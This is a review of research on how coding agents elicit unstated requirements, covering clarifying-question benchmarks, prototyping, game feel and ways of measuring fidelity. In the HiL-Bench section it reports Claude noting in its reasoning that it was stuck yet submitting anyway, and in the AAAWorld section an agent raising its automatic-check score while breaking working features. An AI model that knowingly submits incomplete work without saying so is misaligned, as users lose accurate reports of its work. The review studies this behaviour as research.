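OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should treat unstated wishes. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people intend and prefer, which amounts to updating P(*w*) before deciding anything.

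The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more specific about questions. It gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and check with the user "as appropriate". A commentary on an earlier version, *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline to state assumptions as well as ask questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

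Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls tacit requirements "background desiderata", meaning "implicit standards and preferences a response should conform to". For example, a user may expect Claude to keep to the programming language already in use. Users might not mention these requirements even if asked about their goals, which is also true of Kano's must-be features. The document says Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

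Both companies leave the threshold to the model's judgement, and neither passage quantifies the burden of a question or the harm from a mistake. OpenAI's 2025 wording is closer to the rule because it focuses on actions that a wrong assumption would spoil. Ambiguity alone is an unreliable guide to when to ask. It may be very unclear where new cards should appear in a list, but that isn't worth a question if the user can change it in a setting. Conversely, an agent may be 98% sure that "remove" means permanent deletion. Few people would call that ambiguous, but if the team would need a working day to recreate the lost cards, the expected loss is nearly 10 minutes, and the agent should ask.

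## How much clarifying questions help coding agents

CONTRA's better questions led to few extra working programs, but its tasks were self-contained programming problems, where a model's defaults may often be right. Questions make much more difference when a client wants a complete program built to their own needs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference on paid commissions from real clients.

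### Freelance jobs with a simulated client

The benchmark has 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra read each job's original request and the conversation that followed, and extracted 512 requirements that mattered for delivery, about five per task. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

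The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of project files. It can read the files and put any number of questions to a simulated client, another AI model that has the full requirements. A third model checks each reply before the agent sees it. Once the agent judges that it has enough information, it gets no more help.

Two runs then start from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software and passes the task only if the software passes every hidden test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, and a judge scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The runs are separate because a question about refunds, for example, could alert the agent to a rule it had missed when building the software.

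To find out how much the conversation helped, Li and colleagues also ran two of the models with no client and with the full requirements from the start:

| Model | Information | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Score on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No client | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Questions first | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Full requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
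| GLM-5.3 Flash | No client | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Questions first | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Full requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since the low end of the 95% interval is 33 points for Luna and 25 for Flash. For Luna, asking questions closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having the full requirements, compared with 52% for Flash.

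Those percentages depend on all-or-nothing marking, in which one missed requirement fails the whole task. With each requirement counted separately, asking questions closed about 81% of the gap for Luna and 76% for Flash. The pass rates understate how happy a client who could accept one missing feature would be with the results.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with what clients care about. The hidden tests work only if the program starts and formats its output in the expected way, and agents had instructions to ask about both. An agent with no client to ask could build something useful and still fail because it chose a different field name.

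The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions, and Claude Opus 5 passed 63%, a gap too small to rank them with confidence. Li and colleagues did not run either model without a client, so the benefit of asking is known only for Luna and Flash, the two cheapest models in the study. Stronger models might benefit less because they guess better, or more because they ask better questions.

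### Noticing that something is missing

SWE-Clar instructed agents to ask questions, so its results do not show whether an agent would notice a gap unprompted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each report, and every agent received either the original or the summary. A good agent would ask questions about the summaries and start work on the originals without asking.

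When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions with any prompt. Llama 3.1 asked too often, with questions for 95% of the complete reports under moderate encouragement.

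These models are old, and the test made missing information easy to spot, because the summaries had lost their error messages and code samples. Missing requirements are harder to spot in "Make me Minesweeper", which reads like a complete request.

The gaps are harder to see in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 300 tasks, an agent either repairs software or turns a plain-English question into a database query. Human annotators put three to five "blockers" in each task by removing a fact, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. For example, in one task the agent must count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how quick a stop must be. The agent can use a tool to question a simulated human, and it must resolve every blocker to pass a task.

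With all the facts supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, it solved 39%. On the repair tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4 did worse when it had to decide what to ask, solving 17% of the database tasks and 1% of the repair tasks, mostly because it seldom asked. Claude often failed differently. In 45% of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

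Models have improved a great deal at this since April 2026. In early December, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, apparently by the same three-attempt measure. Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on that list but 24% in the page's older text, so the test conditions may have changed. Even so, the best score on the current list is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

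Training may account for some of the improvement. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on repair tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something general about spotting gaps.

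The software around a model matters too. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), tested the same kind of task in commercial coding tools. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Adding a second tool for asking, and instructions about when and how to ask, raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%.

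One change that helped Claude Code was a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. That rule suits HiL-Bench, which excludes any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching. It would be a bad rule for a request to copy a familiar game or app, because the agent can infer most answers from the original.

### Asking a useful question

An agent that knows something is missing still has to ask about the right thing. *ClarEval* tests this on 750 short programming problems. It rewrites each problem in three ways: leaving out the goal, leaving out technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user then answers the agent's questions.

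GPT-5 Coder's first message asked about 66% of the missing conditions, and by the end of the conversation it had cleared up 95%, so even a problem that fits in a paragraph can need follow-up questions. The benchmark also measures speed by averaging the turn in which an agent settled each condition, which was 1.5 for GPT-5 Coder and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Several models scored close together on the first message, so they differed most clearly in how much of the user's time they took.

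In Ambig-SWE, the more efficient agents looked for answers before asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked four questions on average. When the prompt required it to ask, Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and needed six questions to get about the same amount of information. DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug was unlikely to know. Llama asked questions so general ("Are there any existing workarounds?") that the answers were of little use.

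On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. The request alone did not show, for instance, that seven columns could each be the "overall" rating.

A case in *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a clarifying question can prevent. The benchmark has 30 long tasks that extend existing programs, with simulated users who reveal what they want over many messages. In one session, a user who runs a forum and cannot code complains that some uploaded files have "something extra" at the front of their names and asks the agent to remove it.

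Claude Opus 5 read the code first. The extra text was "files/", the folder part of the path, which the forum recorded for topic thumbnails but not for files attached to posts. The agent explained that either removing or adding the prefix everywhere would make the names match, and recommended adding it because removing it would lose the folder information. The user replied that they "had it backwards". The agent then added the prefix and converted the existing records. If it had removed the prefix, as the user first asked, the names would have matched, but the forum's file paths would have broken the convention that the task required.

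Deng and colleagues contrast this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which started work without asking and later deviated from the required interfaces. But the simulated user had given Sol a different opening request, to redo all the uploads from scratch, so the comparison is illustrative rather than controlled.

Across the whole benchmark, models that asked more questions did not reliably get better results. Opus 5 asked a question in 55% of its turns and Sol in 19%, yet they passed almost the same share of the tests for new features, 52.2% and 51.5%. Hy3 asked nearly as often as Opus 5 and passed 38.7%. The forum question was valuable because the agent had found a conflict in the code and could describe the consequences of each choice.

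#### Before the work or during it

Li and colleagues have some evidence that early questions are realistic. Many requirements in the original Upwork conversations were missing from the client's first message, and on average 69.2% of these emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time. The dates do not show when the freelancer began programming, and clients may have added some of the remaining requirements after seeing work.

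Li and colleagues also tested a version of SWE-Clar in which the agent could keep asking questions while it built. Luna passed only 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Both also scored lower on the questions about what the client wanted. The researchers suggest that answers arriving midway got mixed up with the agent's earlier assumptions and half-finished code. Stronger models might handle this better.

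This fits HiL-Bench's finding that agents need to explore before they can ask. SWE-Clar's agents could read the project files before asking the client a question, but they had to wait to build. For a reference request, the corresponding order would be to run the original, ask the user, and then build.

### Using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required agents to ask questions, to see how they used the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the score it got with complete bug reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, then searched the code for them even after being told. It solved 52% of the problems where it had been told the location and 55% of those where it had not.

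In SWE-Clar, agents sometimes misunderstood requirements that the client had fully explained. The models later described between 2.8% and 6.4% of these requirements wrongly, and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely.

A larger problem was that the agents chose to stop asking questions too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents could infer some of the rest from the project files.

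Understanding a requirement did not guarantee working code either. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, depending on the model, the agent described the requirement correctly but its code failed the test. In one task, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error if its historical data were malformed. But its code first converted the input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error. An agent could catch this by turning each answer from the client into a test, as it can with each observation of an original program.

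Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions and 25 when given the full requirements, so roughly half of the 51 failures came from missing information and the rest would probably have happened anyway.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *ICAE-Bench*, using tasks closer to copying. They took 480 tasks from real open-source programs in 12 programming languages, wrote a detailed specification of each program, then removed details to produce a vague product request. A simulated user can supply the missing details, but only from a fixed set of records. The six models they tested usually reproduced the behaviour described in the request but had trouble with hidden constraints and extreme cases. Asking questions closed only part of the gap, and agents that uncovered more constraints did not necessarily pass more tests. Peng and colleagues think the main difficulty is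 retaining the answers and building a coherent program from them.

### What simulated users leave out

All six benchmarks use a simulated user, so that every agent faces the same user and the researchers know the right answers. In SWE-Clar, the simulated user has a complete written specification, answers truthfully and corrects the agent's false assumptions, whereas real users often discover what they want as they go.

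The simulated client made mistakes even though it had the specification. The checking model sent back the first drafts of 561 of the 4,418 replies. Li and colleagues counted 53.5% of those drafts as wrong, or about 7% of all replies. Most were right after revision. Nobody checks a real client's replies, so an agent would sometimes build from a wrong answer.

Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. HiL-Bench's simulated user replies "irrelevant question" unless the question targets one of the blockers. If an agent asks SWE-Clar's simulated client for all the requirements at once, the client tells it to choose a topic. A person might well answer a clumsy question by explaining their real concern, which neither simulation would do.

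SWE-Journey comes closest to modelling users who know less. Deng and colleagues derived four types of user from records of real coding sessions, and ran 13 models with each type on the same tasks:

| Simulated user | Messages per session | Turns in which the agent asked | Tests passed for new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 30% | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 20% | 30.5% |
| New developer | 25.8 | 26% | 35.6% |
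| Software architect | 25.9 | 40% | 78.5% |

The same models did more than three times as well with an architect as with a non-coder, so SWE-Clar's results may not apply to ordinary users. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of knowledgeable answers, because the four user types also differ in how much they volunteer, how closely they direct the work and how readily they accept it. When Deng and colleagues gave 11 of the models every requirement in a single prompt, the average score was 60.3%, higher than with any user except the architect.

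Even the simulated non-coder has advantages over a real one. The model playing the part has a hidden checklist of the requirements and can run the hidden tests, so although it may describe a symptom badly, it has a definite right answer to refer to.

A real person who asks for Tetris may not know what should happen when a piece rotates against a wall. A simulated client can answer that question, so tests with simulated clients overstate the value of asking about such details. They give a better estimate of the value of asking about the user's own circumstances, because real users can usually answer those questions too.

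### From commissions to copies

SWE-Clar's clients wanted software for their own businesses, so there was no original for the agent to remember or run. That helps explain why Luna passed only 6% of the tasks when it had no client to ask. An agent asked for a copy of Minesweeper already knows far more of the requirements, so it has less to gain from asking questions.

In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied missing facts from its own knowledge when it had no access to a user, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this may have raised its score. The tasks came from well-known public projects, and an agent's knowledge of a famous game could help it in the same way.

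Questions can still matter for copies, even when they reveal few requirements. Suppose a team can't use its Trello clone unless it meets five requirements. The agent learns four by running Trello, but it has to ask to learn the fifth, that interns must not see the salaries board. That question adds only a fifth of the requirements, but without the answer the agent would build a program the team can't use. HiL-Bench is informative about this kind of gap because its blockers are facts that an agent can't find by exploring.

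The commissions also differ in how patient the user is likely to be. A client spending $4,000 will put up with a long conversation, and SWE-Clar neither limits nor penalizes questions. Someone who wants a game to play at lunch may answer only one or two.

None of these six studies gives an agent a named original to run and also varies whether it can question the user. A suitable experiment would have four conditions: with and without the original, and with and without questions. If *S* is the average score in a condition, the value of asking is

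*G*₀ = *S*(questions, no original) − *S*(no questions, no original)

*G*₁ = *S*(questions, original) − *S*(no questions, original)

If *G*₁ is much smaller than *G*₀, the original already supplies most of what the user could tell the agent, and results like SWE-Clar's overstate the benefit of clarifying questions for copies. If *G*₁ is as large or larger, running the original may help the agent ask better questions.

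The users would have to be real people with different histories, such as some who grew up with Game Boy Tetris and some who have played only modern versions. They could try several editions beforehand and record which behaviours they want, so the researchers would know when a user's answer was wrong. The score should reflect those preferences as well as fidelity to the original, and count the minutes each user spent answering. Including a few programs released after the models were trained would limit how much the models could rely on memory.

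The results would be most useful broken down by type of detail, since asking about wall kicks may add nothing in the same condition where asking about the edition still helps.

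## Judging a first version and correcting it

Some details are pointless to ask about, such as how long a Tetris piece should rest before it locks, but many players would feel it if a copy got them wrong. If the agent can't find such a detail elsewhere, it has to build a version and let the user try it.

### Showing a version instead of asking

Software engineers call this problem IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it". Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, contrasted it with the days when teams settled requirements before designing anything. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of a requirements textbook, describes an analyst who asks a buyer what a new chemical-tracking system should do. The buyer can't describe it and replies with Boehm's phrase.

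The usual remedy is a *prototype*, which Modern Analyst's *Perfect Your Requirements and Designs With Prototypes* defines as a "partial, preliminary, or possible solution". People can react to it while changes are still easy to make. Descriptions and pictures are a poor substitute. In *Up-Front Requirements*, Shore recalls a project whose team wrote its requirements carefully and had the customers sign them. After the first release, the team learned that the software was unusable without two features it had postponed as unimportant. The team later learned that one customer, who had signed a document full of screenshots, had expected a web application rather than a Windows one.

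A coding agent can often skip the sketch and show a working program. Claude Code, for example, built its Minesweeper in under five minutes. The agent should still ask first when answering a question would take the user much less time than correcting a wrong guess.

The evidence that prototypes lead to better software is thin. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, found few studies of how any method of gathering requirements affects the later stages of a project. Prototypes also risk *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. According to an article on AgileConnection, one advantage of prototypes is that they begin to shape what users expect. Shaping expectations can also hide a mistake. A manager who sees a Trello clone that sorts cards by date may spend the whole conversation on its colours, and get used to the sorting before remembering that the team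 relied on arranging cards in its own order.

How often users simply accept the first version of a copy is unknown, but the agent can guard against this with little effort. Before showing the manager anything, it can ask what they last did in Trello. It can also offer two versions at once, such as a Tetris that switches between NES and modern rules, so that the player compares them with each other instead of accepting the first.

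### The feel of a jump

Game designers use the term *game feel* for much of what players recognise but can't describe. Steve Swink, who wrote a book on it, defined it partly as "real-time control of virtual objects in a simulated space". *Designing Game Feel* (Pichlmair and Johansen, 2020) surveys more than 200 sources on how designers produce it.

One example is *coyote time*, a short grace period in which a character who has run off a ledge can still jump. The name comes from the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who falls only after he notices there is no ground beneath him. A player who presses the button slightly late still gets the jump and believes they timed it well. Without the grace period, the character drops, and the player is likely to think the button press didn't register. Hardly anyone would list coyote time as a requirement, because players don't notice it when it works.

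Games also accept a jump press that comes too early, storing it until the character lands. *Braid* stores it for 0.23 seconds and Mario for only one or two frames, according to the survey. Maddy Makes Games' *Celeste & Forgiveness* lists ten such allowances in the platform game *Celeste*, all "fudged a tiny bit in the player's favor".

An agent that knows about coyote time might add it to every platform game it copies, but this guess from genre would sometimes be wrong. In the essay *Stop Implementing Coyote Time*, game developer Kayin argues that fast, slippery games need it but slow games such as *La-Mulana* do not. If the character in the original falls as soon as it leaves a ledge, a copy that allows late jumps is easier than the game the user remembers.

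*Input delay*, the time between pressing a button and seeing the result, is harder to judge because no single limit suits every game. *Am I Playing Better Now?* (2025) reports that studies have found effects starting at delays from 23 to 500 milliseconds, and that fast games are the most sensitive. *Cross-Device Motion Interaction via Apple's Native System Frameworks* (2025) cites evidence that performance in platform games holds steady up to about 50 milliseconds, though experts can notice a delay of 15. In one study of aiming described in *The Esports Frontier* (2022), players scored up to twice as much with a delay of 25 milliseconds as with 85.

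An agent that can run the original can measure some of this. *Mechanics Automatically Recognized via Interactive Observation* (2017) cites a description of jumping that uses 21 features, and presents a method for observing NES games in an emulator to work out how a character jumps.

A copy that matches the original's measurements may still not satisfy players, as the studio Vicarious Visions found when it remade three *Crash Bandicoot* games from the 1990s. PlayStation Blog's *Crash Bandicoot N. Sane Trilogy rebuilds the PSone classics* (2016) reports that the original code was almost unusable. In Activision's *Go Ahead and Jump!*, the studio says it started from the third game's controls and tuned each game until its jump measurements matched the original's. Fans still noticed a difference, particularly in the first game. The studio confirmed that the character now fell faster when the player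 released the button, and that a new collision detection system made some jumps less forgiving. It warned that players with muscle memory from the originals might find the remake harder.

Andy Gavin, who co-created the original, gave a different explanation. In Nintendo Life's *Crash Bandicoot N.Sane Trilogy* (2025), he says the remake ignores how long the player holds the button, so every jump has the same height. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the studio's account, in which releasing the button early brings the character down sooner. Both agree that the jump differs from the original's. When a user complains about how a copy feels, the agent should take the complaint seriously but measure both programs before accepting the user's explanation.

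### Players rate what agents build

In *AAAWorld*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people play and rate games built by agents. Their benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each based on a commercial game from the Steam store. For each task, an agent gets one prompt and builds a playable 3D scene for the browser. The main study's human ratings cover 135 of the tasks, and the researchers are holding back the rest for later rounds.

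Sixty-three screened players gave 11,794 usable ratings without knowing which model had built which game. Before each session, players read a description of the original game and watched a video of it. After playing the new game, they scored its *Reference Attainment*, the percentage of the original's quality that it reached. A score under 50 means the game is clearly worse than others of its kind, and 75 or more means it is close to the original.

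The first 120 tasks fall into three tiers, according to how well an early build by Gemini 3.7 Flash did on an automatic check. The other 15 form a separate challenge, on which the researchers later tested three newer models. These are the average scores with the same agent software, OpenCode:

| Model | Easy (30 tasks) | Medium (40) | Hard (50) | Challenge (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | 48.1 |
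| Opus 5.5 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | 45.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.6 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | – | 38.2 |

No model reached an average of 50 on any set. The order of the leaders is uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5.5 on the first 120 tasks and lost to it on the challenge. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is also well within the margin of error.

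#### What the automatic check missed

For the automatic check, GPT-6 Astra operates each game in a browser. It first checks that the game starts and is playable, then marks it on up to 41 criteria, such as whether the keys respond and the score updates. Games that started averaged 84.8 on this check and 39.9 from players.

The check's scores and the players' average ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.174, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Among games that scored at least 80 on the check, the correlation was 0.025. Disagreement among the players explains little of this, because the average ratings had a reliability of 0.727, which would lower a correlation of 0.20 only to about 0.17. These correlations leave out games that fail to start, which the check does catch, but it is almost no help in predicting which of two working games people will prefer.

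#### Four rounds of revision

The researchers then tested whether feedback improves a first version. GPT-6 Astra had built each of the 15 challenge games with two kinds of agent software, and it revised all 30 builds three more times under each of four kinds of guidance. The table gives the average change from the first round to the fourth:

| Guidance for each revision | Players' rating | Automatic score |
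|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts to extend, test and polish | −0.25 | +2.30 |
| The automatic check's report | −3.35 | +3.97 |
| Notes from experienced developers | +3.21 | +2.51 |
| Players' scores and comments | +5.06 | +2.93 |

When the agent worked from the automatic report, its score on the check rose the most, but players liked the games less. The agent damaged things that had been working. Players graded each build on stability, playability, visuals and feedback, and 88 of those grades were acceptable at the start. After three revisions, 60 of the 88 were still acceptable when the agent used the report, compared with 80 when it used player feedback.

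In the first version of one racing game, pressing right steered the car left. The agent corrected this after player feedback. Checking only that the keys respond and do different things would have missed the error.

The gain of 5.06 is probably an overestimate. More than a third of the final ratings for the player-guided games came from people who had already commented on an earlier version of the same game, and they may have rated it higher because they were pleased to see their advice followed. Without these raters, the lead over the report-guided games fell from 8.9 points to 3.7 with one kind of agent software and from 7.9 to 5.0 with the other. The experiment used only one model, so others might handle an automatic report better.

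#### A minute of play

The median session lasted 73 seconds, which is long enough to notice reversed steering but not to find out whether level 20 is fair or whether a practised player's habits still work. The agents also built single scenes rather than whole games.

The prompts allowed agents to borrow only the original game's core mechanics and banned its names, characters and artwork. Reference Attainment therefore measures how good a game is compared with the original more than how closely it matches. This is the most important limit on applying the results to requests for a copy.

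### Three measures of fidelity

Researchers have measured copies in three main ways. MirrorCode requires output identical to the original's. SWE-Recreation counts the workflows a user can complete, and GameCraft Bench does something similar for games, replaying recorded play and scoring it against a hidden list. AAAWorld relies on human judgement.

Each would find different faults in a copy of Minesweeper:

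| Difference from the original | Identical output | Completed workflows | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mine moved from the first click goes to a random square | Finds it, if both games start with the same board | Misses it | Almost everyone misses it |
| Squares open a fifth of a second late | Misses it, unless the test records timing | Misses it | Most players probably notice |
| Chording is missing | Finds it, if a test includes chording | Finds it, if the list includes chording | Finds it, if the player uses chording |
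| A message has slightly different wording | Fails the copy | Ignores it | Few players care |

Requiring the copy's output to match the original's exactly is the strictest test, but it treats incidental behaviour as a requirement and misses anything the tests don't record. Checking whether users can complete the same workflows allows for harmless differences, but somebody has to think of each workflow first. People who try the copy can notice faults that nobody listed, but only the ones they encounter, and their judgements mix how closely it resembles the original with how much they enjoy it.

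The choice of test should depend on what relies on the copy. If other programs will read its output, a single changed character can break them, so the test should be whether the output is identical to the original's. A Trello clone should be tested with workflows that include reloading the page. A platform game should be tested by people playing it, preferably people who know the original, after an automatic check removes builds that don't start.

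### When corrections arrive one at a time

A user's reaction is useful only if the agent can act on it without breaking the rest of the program. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) tested this with 75 programming tasks from existing benchmarks. A simulated user opens with a short, vague request, inspects the agent's files after each attempt, and raises one problem at a time. The researchers modelled this user on the most common type in a collection of real coding sessions, an expert who writes brief messages and is particular about details.

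With complete instructions at the start, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0%. When the requirements came out during review, they solved 26.7% and 24.7% respectively, and each attempt cost 2.3 and 3.5 times as much. The researchers also tried a user who explained the requirements when asked. Each model then solved 29.3%, so the slow release of requirements seems to account for only part of the drop.

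The best models' programs eventually appeared to address more than 90% of the goals, but most still failed the final tests. GPT-5.5 identified causes of failure in 287 failed attempts. About a third of these causes were ordinary bugs, and another third were requirements that the agent had heard but never built. About 12% were flaws in the benchmark, because the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement.

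A few failures were *regressions*, in which a later change breaks something that worked. In one session, the user specified what a program should do when it had no key for merging two lists. The agent revised the program to handle this case, then undid the fix in later revisions. Keeping each correction as a test would catch this. *UserSWE* (2026), a newer benchmark with 72 tasks, reruns its tests after every turn, which should show when a correction breaks something else. Some users also change their minds after seeing the work, and *SWE-DIVE* (2026) simulates such a user, called the "Mind Changer". An agent working with one has to remove outdated tests as well as add new ones.

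Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 109 tasks in *SWE-Together* from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. A simulated user pursues the original user's goals and speaks up only when the agent's work gives a reason to, so a better agent can avoid some corrections. The researchers counted each explicit correction as 1 and each hint as 0.2. By this count, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections on average and succeeded in 63% of its attempts, while MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17 and succeeded in 40%. Across the seven models, those that succeeded more often tended to need fewer corrections (correlation −0.92).

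That relationship is strong, but it comes from only seven models, all of which now have successors. Weaker models made more mistakes, which left users more to correct, so the result doesn't mean that users should correct agents less.

Neither simulated user could have helped with the jump in *Crash Bandicoot*. The one in *SWE-INTERACT* can search the agent's files but can't run the program, and the one in *SWE-Together* can't see the screen. The two benchmarks show how agents handle corrections that someone can put into words, but not how they handle vague complaints about how a program feels.

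### What to say with the first version

A user trying a first version reacts to what is on the screen, so the agent should mention anything that isn't shown there. A short note can do this. Naming alternatives the user hasn't seen also makes the user less likely to anchor on the first version.

The note should begin with the version the agent copied, because that determines many other details. It should then list the defaults this user might want changed. The agent can skip the ones nobody would notice, because users won't read a list of fifty choices. The note should end with what the agent left out, which, like Kano's second question, prompts users to think about what they would miss. The agent should also say whether it checked the details against the original or relied on memory, so that the user knows how far to trust them.

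Before writing the note, the agent should compare its copy with a list of the original's features, to catch any defaults it didn't notice choosing. For Minesweeper, the note could read:

> This is Minesweeper as it was in Windows XP, so the Beginner board is 9×9 with 10 mines. I wrote the rules from memory and haven't compared them with the original. Your first square is never a mine, and the clock starts when you open it. Once you have flagged all the mines around a number, pressing both mouse buttons on it opens the other squares around it. The Windows game had no touch controls, so I chose some. On a phone, holding a square flags it, and tapping a number opens the squares around it. I left out sound, custom boards and the best-times table. If you remember an 8×8 Beginner board, you probably played an older version, and I can change the game to match.
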